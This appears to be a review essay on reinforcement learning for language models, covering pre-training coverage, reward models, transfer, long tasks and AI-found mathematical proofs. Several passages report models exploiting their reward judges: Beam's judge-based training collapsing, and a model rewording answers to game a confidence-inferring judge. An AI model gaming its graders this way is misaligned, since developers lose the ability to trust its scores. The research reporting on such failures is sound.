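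The results stabilized after about 10 billion tokens. From then on, reinforcement learning alone gave higher accuracy than SFT alone and matched the two combined, even though the model had not trained on the written solutions. On competition problems, reinforcement learning alone added 5 to 10 points but never matched SFT, because a model that almost never solves such problems learns more from training on written solutions than from reinforcement learning on its own attempts.

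Making more attempts per problem did not remove the need for better preparation. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* compares 5 attempts per problem with 64, including on problems that the base model solved in at most 8 of 64 attempts. The model learned more from each problem with 64 attempts, but both settings usually ended at about the same accuracy, and training with 5 attempts used less compute early on. Cheng and colleagues found that more attempts helped on hard problems, so this result may depend on the model and the range of difficulty.

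The early success also depended on the model's pre-training text, which was 20% mathematics, far more than an ordinary sample of the internet contains. In further experiments on harder problems, Bansal and colleagues found that choosing text to suit the task improved the results of reinforcement learning more than using a larger model did. Coverage probably explains this. A larger model predicts the same text more accurately, but if that text rarely contains a certain kind of solution, an accurate model will rarely write one. Adding such solutions to the text makes them more common in the model's attempts.

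### Mid-training as preparation

Developers can get this benefit without changing the whole pre-training mixture. Mid-training can raise the share of useful text near the end, when the model already has its general knowledge. *OctoThinker* tested this on Llama models, which had gained less from reinforcement learning than Qwen models. After mid-training on high-quality mathematics and worked reasoning, the Llama models closed the gap. However, the long worked examples could make responses wordy and reinforcement learning unstable.

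A model can learn to reason at length without first seeing worked reasoning. MAI-Thinking-1 did, though it was helped by its size and a long training run. For a weaker model, a few demonstrations can greatly reduce the sampling needed. In the product task of Tsilivis and colleagues, for example, reinforcement learning only had to make existing worked solutions more common.

### Problems the model never solves

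Some problems remain too hard for the model even after careful preparation. At a success rate of 5%, 56% of groups of 16 attempts contain at least one success. At 0.1%, under 2% do, so almost all the compute is wasted.

*CoScale-RL* (Chen, Gao and Wu, 2026) therefore uses SFT to raise the success rate first. The method counts a problem as unsolvable if the model succeeds in less than 5% of attempts, and adds more worked solutions to that problem until the model passes the threshold. The problem then moves to reinforcement learning, and if training fails, the method increases the number of attempts per problem. It trains on groups of problems separately, then combines the results by fine-tuning one model on the last 100 correct attempts at each problem.

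The method was tested on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, with 4,700 problems in combinatorics and probability. The comparison models first learned from one solution to each of 32,000 problems, which gave them about the same total number of examples.

| Test | Starting model | One solution per problem, then GRPO | CoScale-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (54 selected problems) | 24.7% | 16.7% | 40.7% |
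| OpenMathReasoning (200 problems held back) | 2.6% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Reasoning GYM (general reasoning) | 6.0% | 8.4% | 6.8% |

Several solutions to the same problem helped the model much more than single solutions to many problems, at least in mathematics. The improvement did not carry over to general reasoning, where the difference from the starting model was within the margin of error.

CoScale-RL also doesn't show that a weak model can get past its limits alone. When the existing solutions ran out, the researchers had QwQ-32B, a much stronger reasoning model, write new ones, so part of the missing coverage came from another model. The same is true of methods that have a model finish a solution started by a stronger one. Partial credit and easier related tasks, which worked on the factory puzzles, don't need a stronger model, but people have to design them.

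### Should reward enter pre-training itself?

All these methods train by imitation first and by reward second. Game-playing programs offer a precedent for dropping imitation. AlphaGo began by imitating human games of Go, while its successor AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself and became stronger. The argument for letting reward shape a model's reasoning from the start is that imitation gives the model human habits that later training may never fully remove.

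The comparison with AlphaZero has a weakness. A random Go player still finishes its games and wins some of them, so AlphaZero had rewards to learn from at the start, but a random language model would earn none. For this reason, Shen and colleagues consider learning from experience alone impractical for language models at present.

A compromise is to use ordinary text as a source of rewards. Reinforcement Pre-Training has the model write out its reasoning before it predicts the next token, and rewards it if the prediction matches the text. NVIDIA's RLP rewards the reasoning according to how much it raises the probability of the true next token. If the reasoning raises that probability from 10% to 60%, the reward is ln 6, or about 1.8. Neither method needs an answer key, so almost any document can supply tasks.

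Both methods still measure success against human text. In the earlier example where 30% of documents give the right answer and 70% repeat an error, a reward for matching the next token would be highest if the model always repeated the error. RLP's reward would be highest if the model gave the right answer 30% of the time, as in ordinary pre-training. These methods can teach a model to think before it predicts, but they don't correct errors that its sources share. Writing out reasoning for each prediction also takes far more compute than predicting the token directly.

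These methods don't usually replace pre-training either. According to *RL Excursions During Pre-Training*, they often start from a model already trained by next-token prediction. The paper's own results, however, support introducing reinforcement learning earlier and more gradually. Bansal and colleagues got their best results by combining the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning objectives through what they call parallel averaging, which also preserved the model's general abilities.

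### Is pre-training still improving?

If reinforcement learning depends so heavily on the base model, its future gains depend partly on whether base models keep improving. Outsiders had little direct evidence about this from the leading companies until 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that most AI methods harness an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. He reports log-perplexity, which is the average cross-entropy loss per token.

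*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, examines the log-perplexity of 13 base models since GPT-3.5 on code from OpenAI's codebase that the company had held back from training. Using a fit of two straight lines, it finds that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has since fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year.

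Such small numbers add up over a long text. At the earlier rate, a typical passage of 100 tokens became about nine times as likely each year. At the later rate, it becomes about six million times as likely each year. If the same held for correct solutions to hard problems, many that were too rare to sample would become common enough for reinforcement learning to use. However, OpenAI's test measures only how well the models predict existing code.

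Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, sees the data as confirmation that pre-training still brings gains, and expects the large companies to keep investing in it. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, a model almost three years older. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Reinforcement learning can therefore add a great deal to base models that are barely improving.

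The recent acceleration is harder to interpret. The LessWrong contributor gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pre-training for two years. On this account, the company solved its problems around March 2026 and applied the research it had accumulated all at once, which would produce a steep drop that need not continue. Raschka would like to see the same data plotted against training compute, which would help separate the effect of better methods from that of larger runs.

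The measurements may also be flawed. Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape is an artefact, and that newer models may simply have trained on more code. OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small. It also changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which makes their loss per token hard to compare. Mowshowitz doubts that these problems explain the overall pattern. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows a curve in which Anthropic's loss has also fallen over time.

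Open models allow a more direct estimate of how much progress comes from better prediction. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and measured the log-perplexity of their base models, adjusted for differences between tokenizers. He then used that figure and the release date to predict each finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Among models whose bases predicted text equally well, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models. The uncertainty in that share is wide, from 35% to 75%.

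Ivanov found about the same result when measuring perplexity on code, web pages or other text, which weakens the objection about code, at least for open models. Not all of the 6.9 points come from reinforcement learning, because distillation, better fine-tuning and longer reasoning also raise scores without changing the base model. Mid-training can also improve a base model's coverage of mathematics or software tasks while hardly changing its average loss on general text, and Ivanov's method would count that gain as progress outside pre-training.

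## How far does the approach reach beyond short tasks with checkable answers?

Most experiments so far have used mathematics or programming problems, which a model can attempt in minutes or hours and a program can check. Much of the work people want from AI is harder to check or repeat. A market report has no answer key, and nobody can run the same business a thousand times to find out which decision helped. Reinforcement learning might still improve such work if skills carry over from checkable tasks, if a model can judge the work in place of an answer key, or if developers can train on much longer tasks.

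### Transfer between domains

Reflection AI and Microsoft AI both trained on some kinds of task and tracked scores on others. In the table, agentic tasks are those where the model uses tools over many steps.

| Model | Trained on | Tested on | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | Only mathematics, science and competitive programming | Software engineering | Scores stayed level |
| Beam | Only software engineering | Mathematics, science and competitive programming | No decline |
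| Beam | Various tasks, none with web search | BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | Rose from 50.1 to 57.9 |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Mathematics and science mixed with agentic tasks | Software engineering and tool use | Improved |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Agentic tasks | Mathematics and science | No change |

The gain on BrowseComp is the best evidence of transfer here. Beam's score had risen by almost 8 points before search tasks were added to its reinforcement learning, 83% of the way through the run. But Reflection AI had first fine-tuned the model on attempts from every training domain, so it had already seen how to use the tools. Scores also depend on the search engine, which the company had changed before the first measurement. Retesting an unchanged model at the end would have helped to rule out changes in the search results as a cause of the gain.

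The two companies' results differ on whether training on mathematics and science helps with software. Microsoft AI trained on both kinds of task together and reports that the mathematics and science tasks also made the run more stable, which may account for part of the benefit it found. The lack of regressions in Beam is consistent with the finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that reinforcement learning leaves older abilities almost unchanged.

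Transfer to a related task can also be incomplete. MAI-Thinking-1 was trained on software repair with a command-line tool, but its training included no environments aimed at general command-line work. It scored 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, which resembles its training tasks, close to the 53.4% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The gap was wider on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, where MAI-Thinking-1 scored 46.0% and Opus scored 65.4%. The comparison is rough because the Opus figures come from Anthropic's own tests.

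Bad habits also transfer from one kind of task to another. Some of Beam's training tasks required it to ask a simulated customer for missing details, and it then began to ask unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. Reflection AI had to add two graders to the reward for conversation. One penalised needless questions and other padding, and the other penalised asking for clarification or refusing when the model should have answered.

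### Physics or a template?

Hage and Buehler (2026), in *BeamPERL*, asked whether a model trained on exact answers learns the underlying physics or only a pattern that fits the answers. (The title refers to structural beams, not Reflection AI's model.) They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 756 questions about a beam with two supports and one load. In every question, the supports were at the two ends of the beam, and the model had to calculate the force at each one. It earned reward for the right answer and the right format.

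The answer follows from two rules, that the forces balance and that their turning effects balance. If a load *P* sits at position *a* and the supports are at positions *s*₁ and *s*₂, the right-hand support carries

$$R = P\,\frac{a - s_1}{s_2 - s_1}$$

When the supports are at the ends of a beam of length *L*, the force on the right support simplifies to *Pa*/*L*. A load of 10 placed 60% of the way along puts 6 on the right support and 4 on the left. If the supports move inwards to 10% and 90% of the length, the correct values are 6.25 and 3.75, but a model that has learned only the short formula will still answer 6 and 4. With the supports at the ends, the short formula also works for several loads, since the model can apply it to each load and add the results.

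The trained model's performance followed the same pattern. On beams with several loads, the share of problems it solved at least once in seven attempts rose throughout training. On beams with moved supports, that share peaked after 80 to 120 training examples and then declined, although the physics is the same. Hage and Buehler conclude that the model learned solution templates and did not internalise the equations.

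The test had only 24 problems. The best version of the model answered 20.8% of them correctly with one attempt, up from 12.5%. With seven attempts per problem, it solved ten problems at least once, up from seven. On the four problems of the familiar type, the share solved at least once stayed at 50% throughout, so training only made the model more reliable on the ones it could already solve.

The training data also didn't reward the model for learning more than a template, since the short formula and the full equations earned the same reward on every question. Lin and colleagues had found that varying the names of the moves taught a fine-tuned model to follow new instructions in Sokoban, and moving the supports in some training questions might help similarly. Beam's nearly one million tasks probably allowed fewer such shortcuts, which may be why its skills carried over better.

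### Rewards from preferences and judges

When a task has no answer key, developers have to build a way to score responses. Microsoft AI trained one of its three specialist models on helpfulness, safety, honesty and style. The reward combined a model of human preferences, models that graded responses against written criteria, and exact checks for requests such as "use fewer than 10 words".

The preference model is a language model fine-tuned on people's ratings. It reads several responses to the same request together, because comparing them makes its scores more consistent, and predicts the rating from 1 to 5 that a person would give each one. It writes the scores in sequence, which makes those after the first noisier. Microsoft therefore runs the model once per response, putting a different response first each time, and keeps only the first score. Each response's reward is the predicted probability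 that it would get a 5.

This kind of model can give high scores to well-written but unacceptable responses. When Microsoft audited a sample, 87.8% of the responses that broke its safety policy still had a preference score of 3 or more. Taking a weighted average of quality and safety scores doesn't reliably fix this. If quality counts for 70% of the reward and safety for 30%, an excellent but unsafe response gets 0.7, while a safe response with a quality score of 0.3 gets 0.51. Microsoft instead gives any response that fails the safety check the minimum reward.

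For some other requests, it ranks the criteria by importance. A less important criterion, such as style, counts only when every attempt in the group ties on the more important ones. This also avoids having to decide how many points of style are worth one point of accuracy.

Developers can change a judging model more quickly than a preference model, because they can rewrite its criteria without collecting new ratings. But rubrics tend to reward longer responses and more formatting. Microsoft worked out a normal range of lengths for each request and penalised responses outside it. Its style judges scored responses only 0, 1 or 2, which proved harder to exploit than finer scales or detailed rubrics for each prompt. According to Microsoft, exact checks were less prone to reward hacking than either kind of learned score.

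Human raters then compared the finished MAI-Thinking-1 with two Anthropic models on 1,276 everyday tasks. They preferred it to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 49% of comparisons and preferred Sonnet in 45%. Against the stronger Opus 4.6, it won 43% and lost 52%. It beat Sonnet on conciseness and style and was about equal in factual accuracy and completeness. Style and length are also the qualities Microsoft's graders scored most directly. However, the models differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not measure how much reinforcement learning contributed.

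### Measured gains in conversation

Reflection AI's experience with Beam better shows how training against a judge can fail and recover. For each prompt, the company saved one response from another model as a benchmark. A judging model compared Beam's response with this benchmark on nine attributes, including correctness, focus and tone, and chose one of five verdicts from strongly worse to strongly better. Scoring each response separately had worked less well because the scores within a group spanned only about a quarter of the scale.

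The first version of this training improved the model and then collapsed as the model learned to exploit the judge. In the second version, the model stopped improving early. The final version used stronger judges, better benchmark responses and fixes for the exploits, and scores rose throughout the run. Reflection AI's automated comparison gave the finished model a predicted win rate of 56.5% against GLM-5.2, another open model. Human raters preferred Reflection AI's model 56.3% of the time.

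Such close agreement required regular human feedback. Every two weeks, annotators rated the latest versions' responses to 200–300 prompts, and Reflection AI adjusted its judges to match. As the model improved, the annotators' priorities shifted from coverage of the question toward focus. A judge that matched human preferences at the start would therefore have grown less accurate during training, even if the model had never learned to exploit it.

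Fine-tuning was important as well. Better fine-tuning data raised the model's expected win rate against GLM-5.2 from 24% to 37% before reinforcement learning began.

Reflection AI also found a way to forecast which habits a reward will spread. If a share *q* of responses shows some habit, such as heavy formatting, the log odds of that habit change at a rate of about

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2c\,g\,q(1-q)$$

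Here *L* is the log odds, *c* is a constant for the training recipe, and *g* is how much higher the reward is for the habit than for the alternatives, in standard deviations within a group. The factor *q*(1 − *q*) is about 25 times as large when *q* is 50% as when it is 1%, so a rare habit spreads slowly at first. Developers can measure *q* and *g* from a few dozen groups before training starts. A related formula predicted how much each part of the reward would rise across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79. The company used these forecasts to change the reward before unwanted habits became common.

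### Rubrics for office work and honesty

Beam also trained on professional tasks that end in a report, spreadsheet or presentation. Each task has a rubric of criteria, weighted by how much they would matter at work. For a budget, one criterion might be that the total equals the sum of the departments' budgets, and another that the summary explains the largest change. A judging model opens the files, checks calculations and sources, and scores each criterion. The reward is 1 if the weighted total passes a threshold and 0 otherwise.

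A document can satisfy a rubric without being useful. To find such cases, Reflection AI gave one model the full rubric and had it try to earn credit, while another model saw only the task. Two judges then scored the same files, one by the rubric and the other by whether the work achieved its purpose. When they disagreed, the rubric was probably faulty. In the company's pipeline for generating such tasks, models from a different family voted to reject more than half of the tasks that had passed the earlier checks.

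For prompts with many instructions, Reflection AI rewarded a response only if it met every criterion. There were about 22 criteria on average. A model that met each one 95% of the time independently would meet all 22 only 32% of the time. This rule produced more fully correct responses than averaging the criteria did, perhaps because fixing the last mistake raises an average only slightly.

Judges are also less reliable with long documents. To avoid using a judge, Reflection AI generated facts in a database, wrote them up as documents, mixed in irrelevant documents, and asked questions whose exact answers could be obtained from the database. This makes part of an open-ended skill checkable, but only the part that involves finding and combining facts.

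A similar compromise is possible for honesty. To discourage guessing, Reflection AI gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer. Answering therefore scores higher on average than declining only when the model is right more than half the time. The company had first tried a five-level scheme, like Microsoft's, that also rewarded appropriate confidence. The judge inferred the model's confidence from its wording, and the model exploited this by changing how it worded its answers.

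With the three-level reward, confident errors fell while accuracy on questions the model could answer stayed about the same. Of the questions the model declined with little reasoning, the share it answered wrongly when it reasoned at length fell from 41% before this training to 12% afterwards. This supports Goldberg's 2023 suggestion that reinforcement learning could teach a model to abstain. The model had to see examples of abstaining first, because it rarely abstained at the start. The training did not teach it any new facts.

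### Why long tasks are hard to learn from

Long tasks make credit assignment harder. In Beam's tasks with a simulated user, conversations averaged about 13 turns and 30 tool calls. GRPO gives useful and mistaken calls within a conversation the same credit.

Partial credit can help by providing a signal when full success is rare, as it did for the factory puzzles, but it can also reward work that is useless until it is finished. Microsoft uses it for its synthetic tool tasks, where a judging model divides each task into parts and scores them separately. Reflection AI gives no partial credit on comparable tasks.

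The length of each attempt is another limit. At Beam's median of 12 minutes per attempt, one slot on a machine could run about 3,360 attempts in four weeks, with the model improving along the way. If each attempt took four weeks, the same slot would complete only one, and the model could not learn from the result until then. Running more attempts in parallel provides more data but does not produce the first result any sooner.

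When Microsoft fine-tuned a model on attempts from runs with a shorter length limit, the model could also lose some of its ability to handle long text, so the company added mid-training data to prevent this.

### Patel's argument about repeatable tasks

Patel (June 2026) argued in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that reinforcement learning needs tasks that are "grindable" as well as checkable. A task is grindable if many copies of the model can attempt it from the same starting point. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project, but a real shopping site would block a thousand agents testing the same checkout.

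Patel thinks this helps explain why models had improved more slowly at using ordinary computer programs than at coding, even though it is easy to check whether an order went through. He also mentions other causes, such as a shortage of good training data with images. Developers can build copies of websites and office programs for models to practise on, but he says this is slow and labour-intensive.

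He acknowledges that this part of the problem may be temporary. Microsoft's pipeline already builds simulated services, such as travel booking and stock management, from plain-English descriptions, and has produced more than 150 environments and 130,000 tasks. These services respond to structured commands, so they are easier to simulate than the screens a person would use. Search is easier still, because reading a web page usually doesn't change it for the next attempt.

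His argument is stronger for tasks such as winning a court case, running a company or helping a candidate win an election. Each result takes months or years, the situation never repeats exactly, and other people respond to what the model does. GRPO requires a group of attempts from the same starting point, which is therefore possible only in a simulation. A simulation accurate enough to replace the real thing would have to predict how customers or voters behave.

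Optimists reply that models don't need to practise every job. Training on millions of varied tasks could teach them to plan, recover from mistakes and learn from new information while they work. This enormous amount of practice would be needed only once and would benefit billions of uses. Beam's improvement at search is a small piece of evidence for this view. But web search is much more similar to software work than running a company is, and Patel calls the extent of such generalisation an open question.

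*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) argued that if a humanlike learner were really close, the whole approach of training on verifiable outcomes would be doomed. By the following June, Patel was less dismissive and saw such training as the way to produce an agent competent enough to start gaining experience in real jobs.

His proposal is to let models learn from that experience. After a week of work that the user approves, the model with the whole week in its context would act as teacher, and the same model without that context would learn to match its predictions. This is on-policy distillation in which the teacher's extra information is the record of the week, so it needs no verifier for each step. But the model must have drawn the right lessons during the week, and a user can be wrong to approve the work. He also suggests that a model could build simulations of its workplace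 and practise in them, which he considers much more speculative.

Lambert expects a less radical change over the next few years. In *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, he predicts that longer training runs and more frequent releases will make models seem to learn continually, even though they do not update themselves from each user's work.

David Silver and Richard Sutton made a broader case for learning from experience in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They expect agents to learn over months or years from their own actions, with rewards based on measurable effects in the world instead of people's advance judgements of what looks good. A health assistant, for example, could learn from changes in a user's heart rate and sleep. Such a reward would avoid a judge's preference for long or polished answers. But the difficulty Patel describes remains, because the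 effects take months to appear, many other things affect sleep, and nobody can restart the user's life to try different advice.

### What do the new mathematical proofs show?

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence that AI systems can go beyond what people have written. In August 2026, an unreleased version of Claude improved a result about the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. It proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros satisfy the hypothesis, up from the previous bound of 41.6%. Anthropic notes that the work drew on decades of human research.

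Larger results followed in the autumn. An internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, this was only the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved. A proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, came in October. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have worked through this proof.

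On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. The proof has no readable version, and Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt to produce one passed 250,000 pages.

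Nobody had written these proofs before, so they cannot be copies of human text. They also show that a system can complete an extremely long task. Lean makes this much easier, because a system can prove a long result in small parts and check each part as soon as it is finished. Many copies of a model can attempt the same part, and a failed attempt does no damage. Mathematics with a proof checker therefore has everything that Patel says a court case or a new company lacks, so success in it is weak evidence that models can handle those tasks.

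We also can't tell from the proofs how much reinforcement learning contributed. Suppose a proof depends on a step that a model finds once in 1,000 attempts. With 5,000 attempts and a checker, the system has a 99% chance of finding it. If reinforcement learning had raised the success rate to one in ten, 44 attempts would give the same chance, and the resulting proof would be the same.

The public details concern the search more than the training. *Anthropic's Unreleased Claude Model Achieves Breakthrough on Riemann Hypothesis*, a short online summary, reports that the August result took 31 million tokens and 60 sub-agents over several days. That is as many tokens as about 240 attempts at MAI-Thinking-1's maximum length. A system from May 2026 relied on search even more explicitly. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) explains that a language model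 proposed proof strategies and Lean checked each step, and together they solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

Reinforcement learning probably helped, since it is the stage that trains models in long reasoning with checked answers. But better pre-training, heavy computation during the search and human guidance could also explain much of the progress. Running the same search with a model from before and after reinforcement learning would help to separate these causes, but no developer appears to have published such a comparison for any of these proofs.
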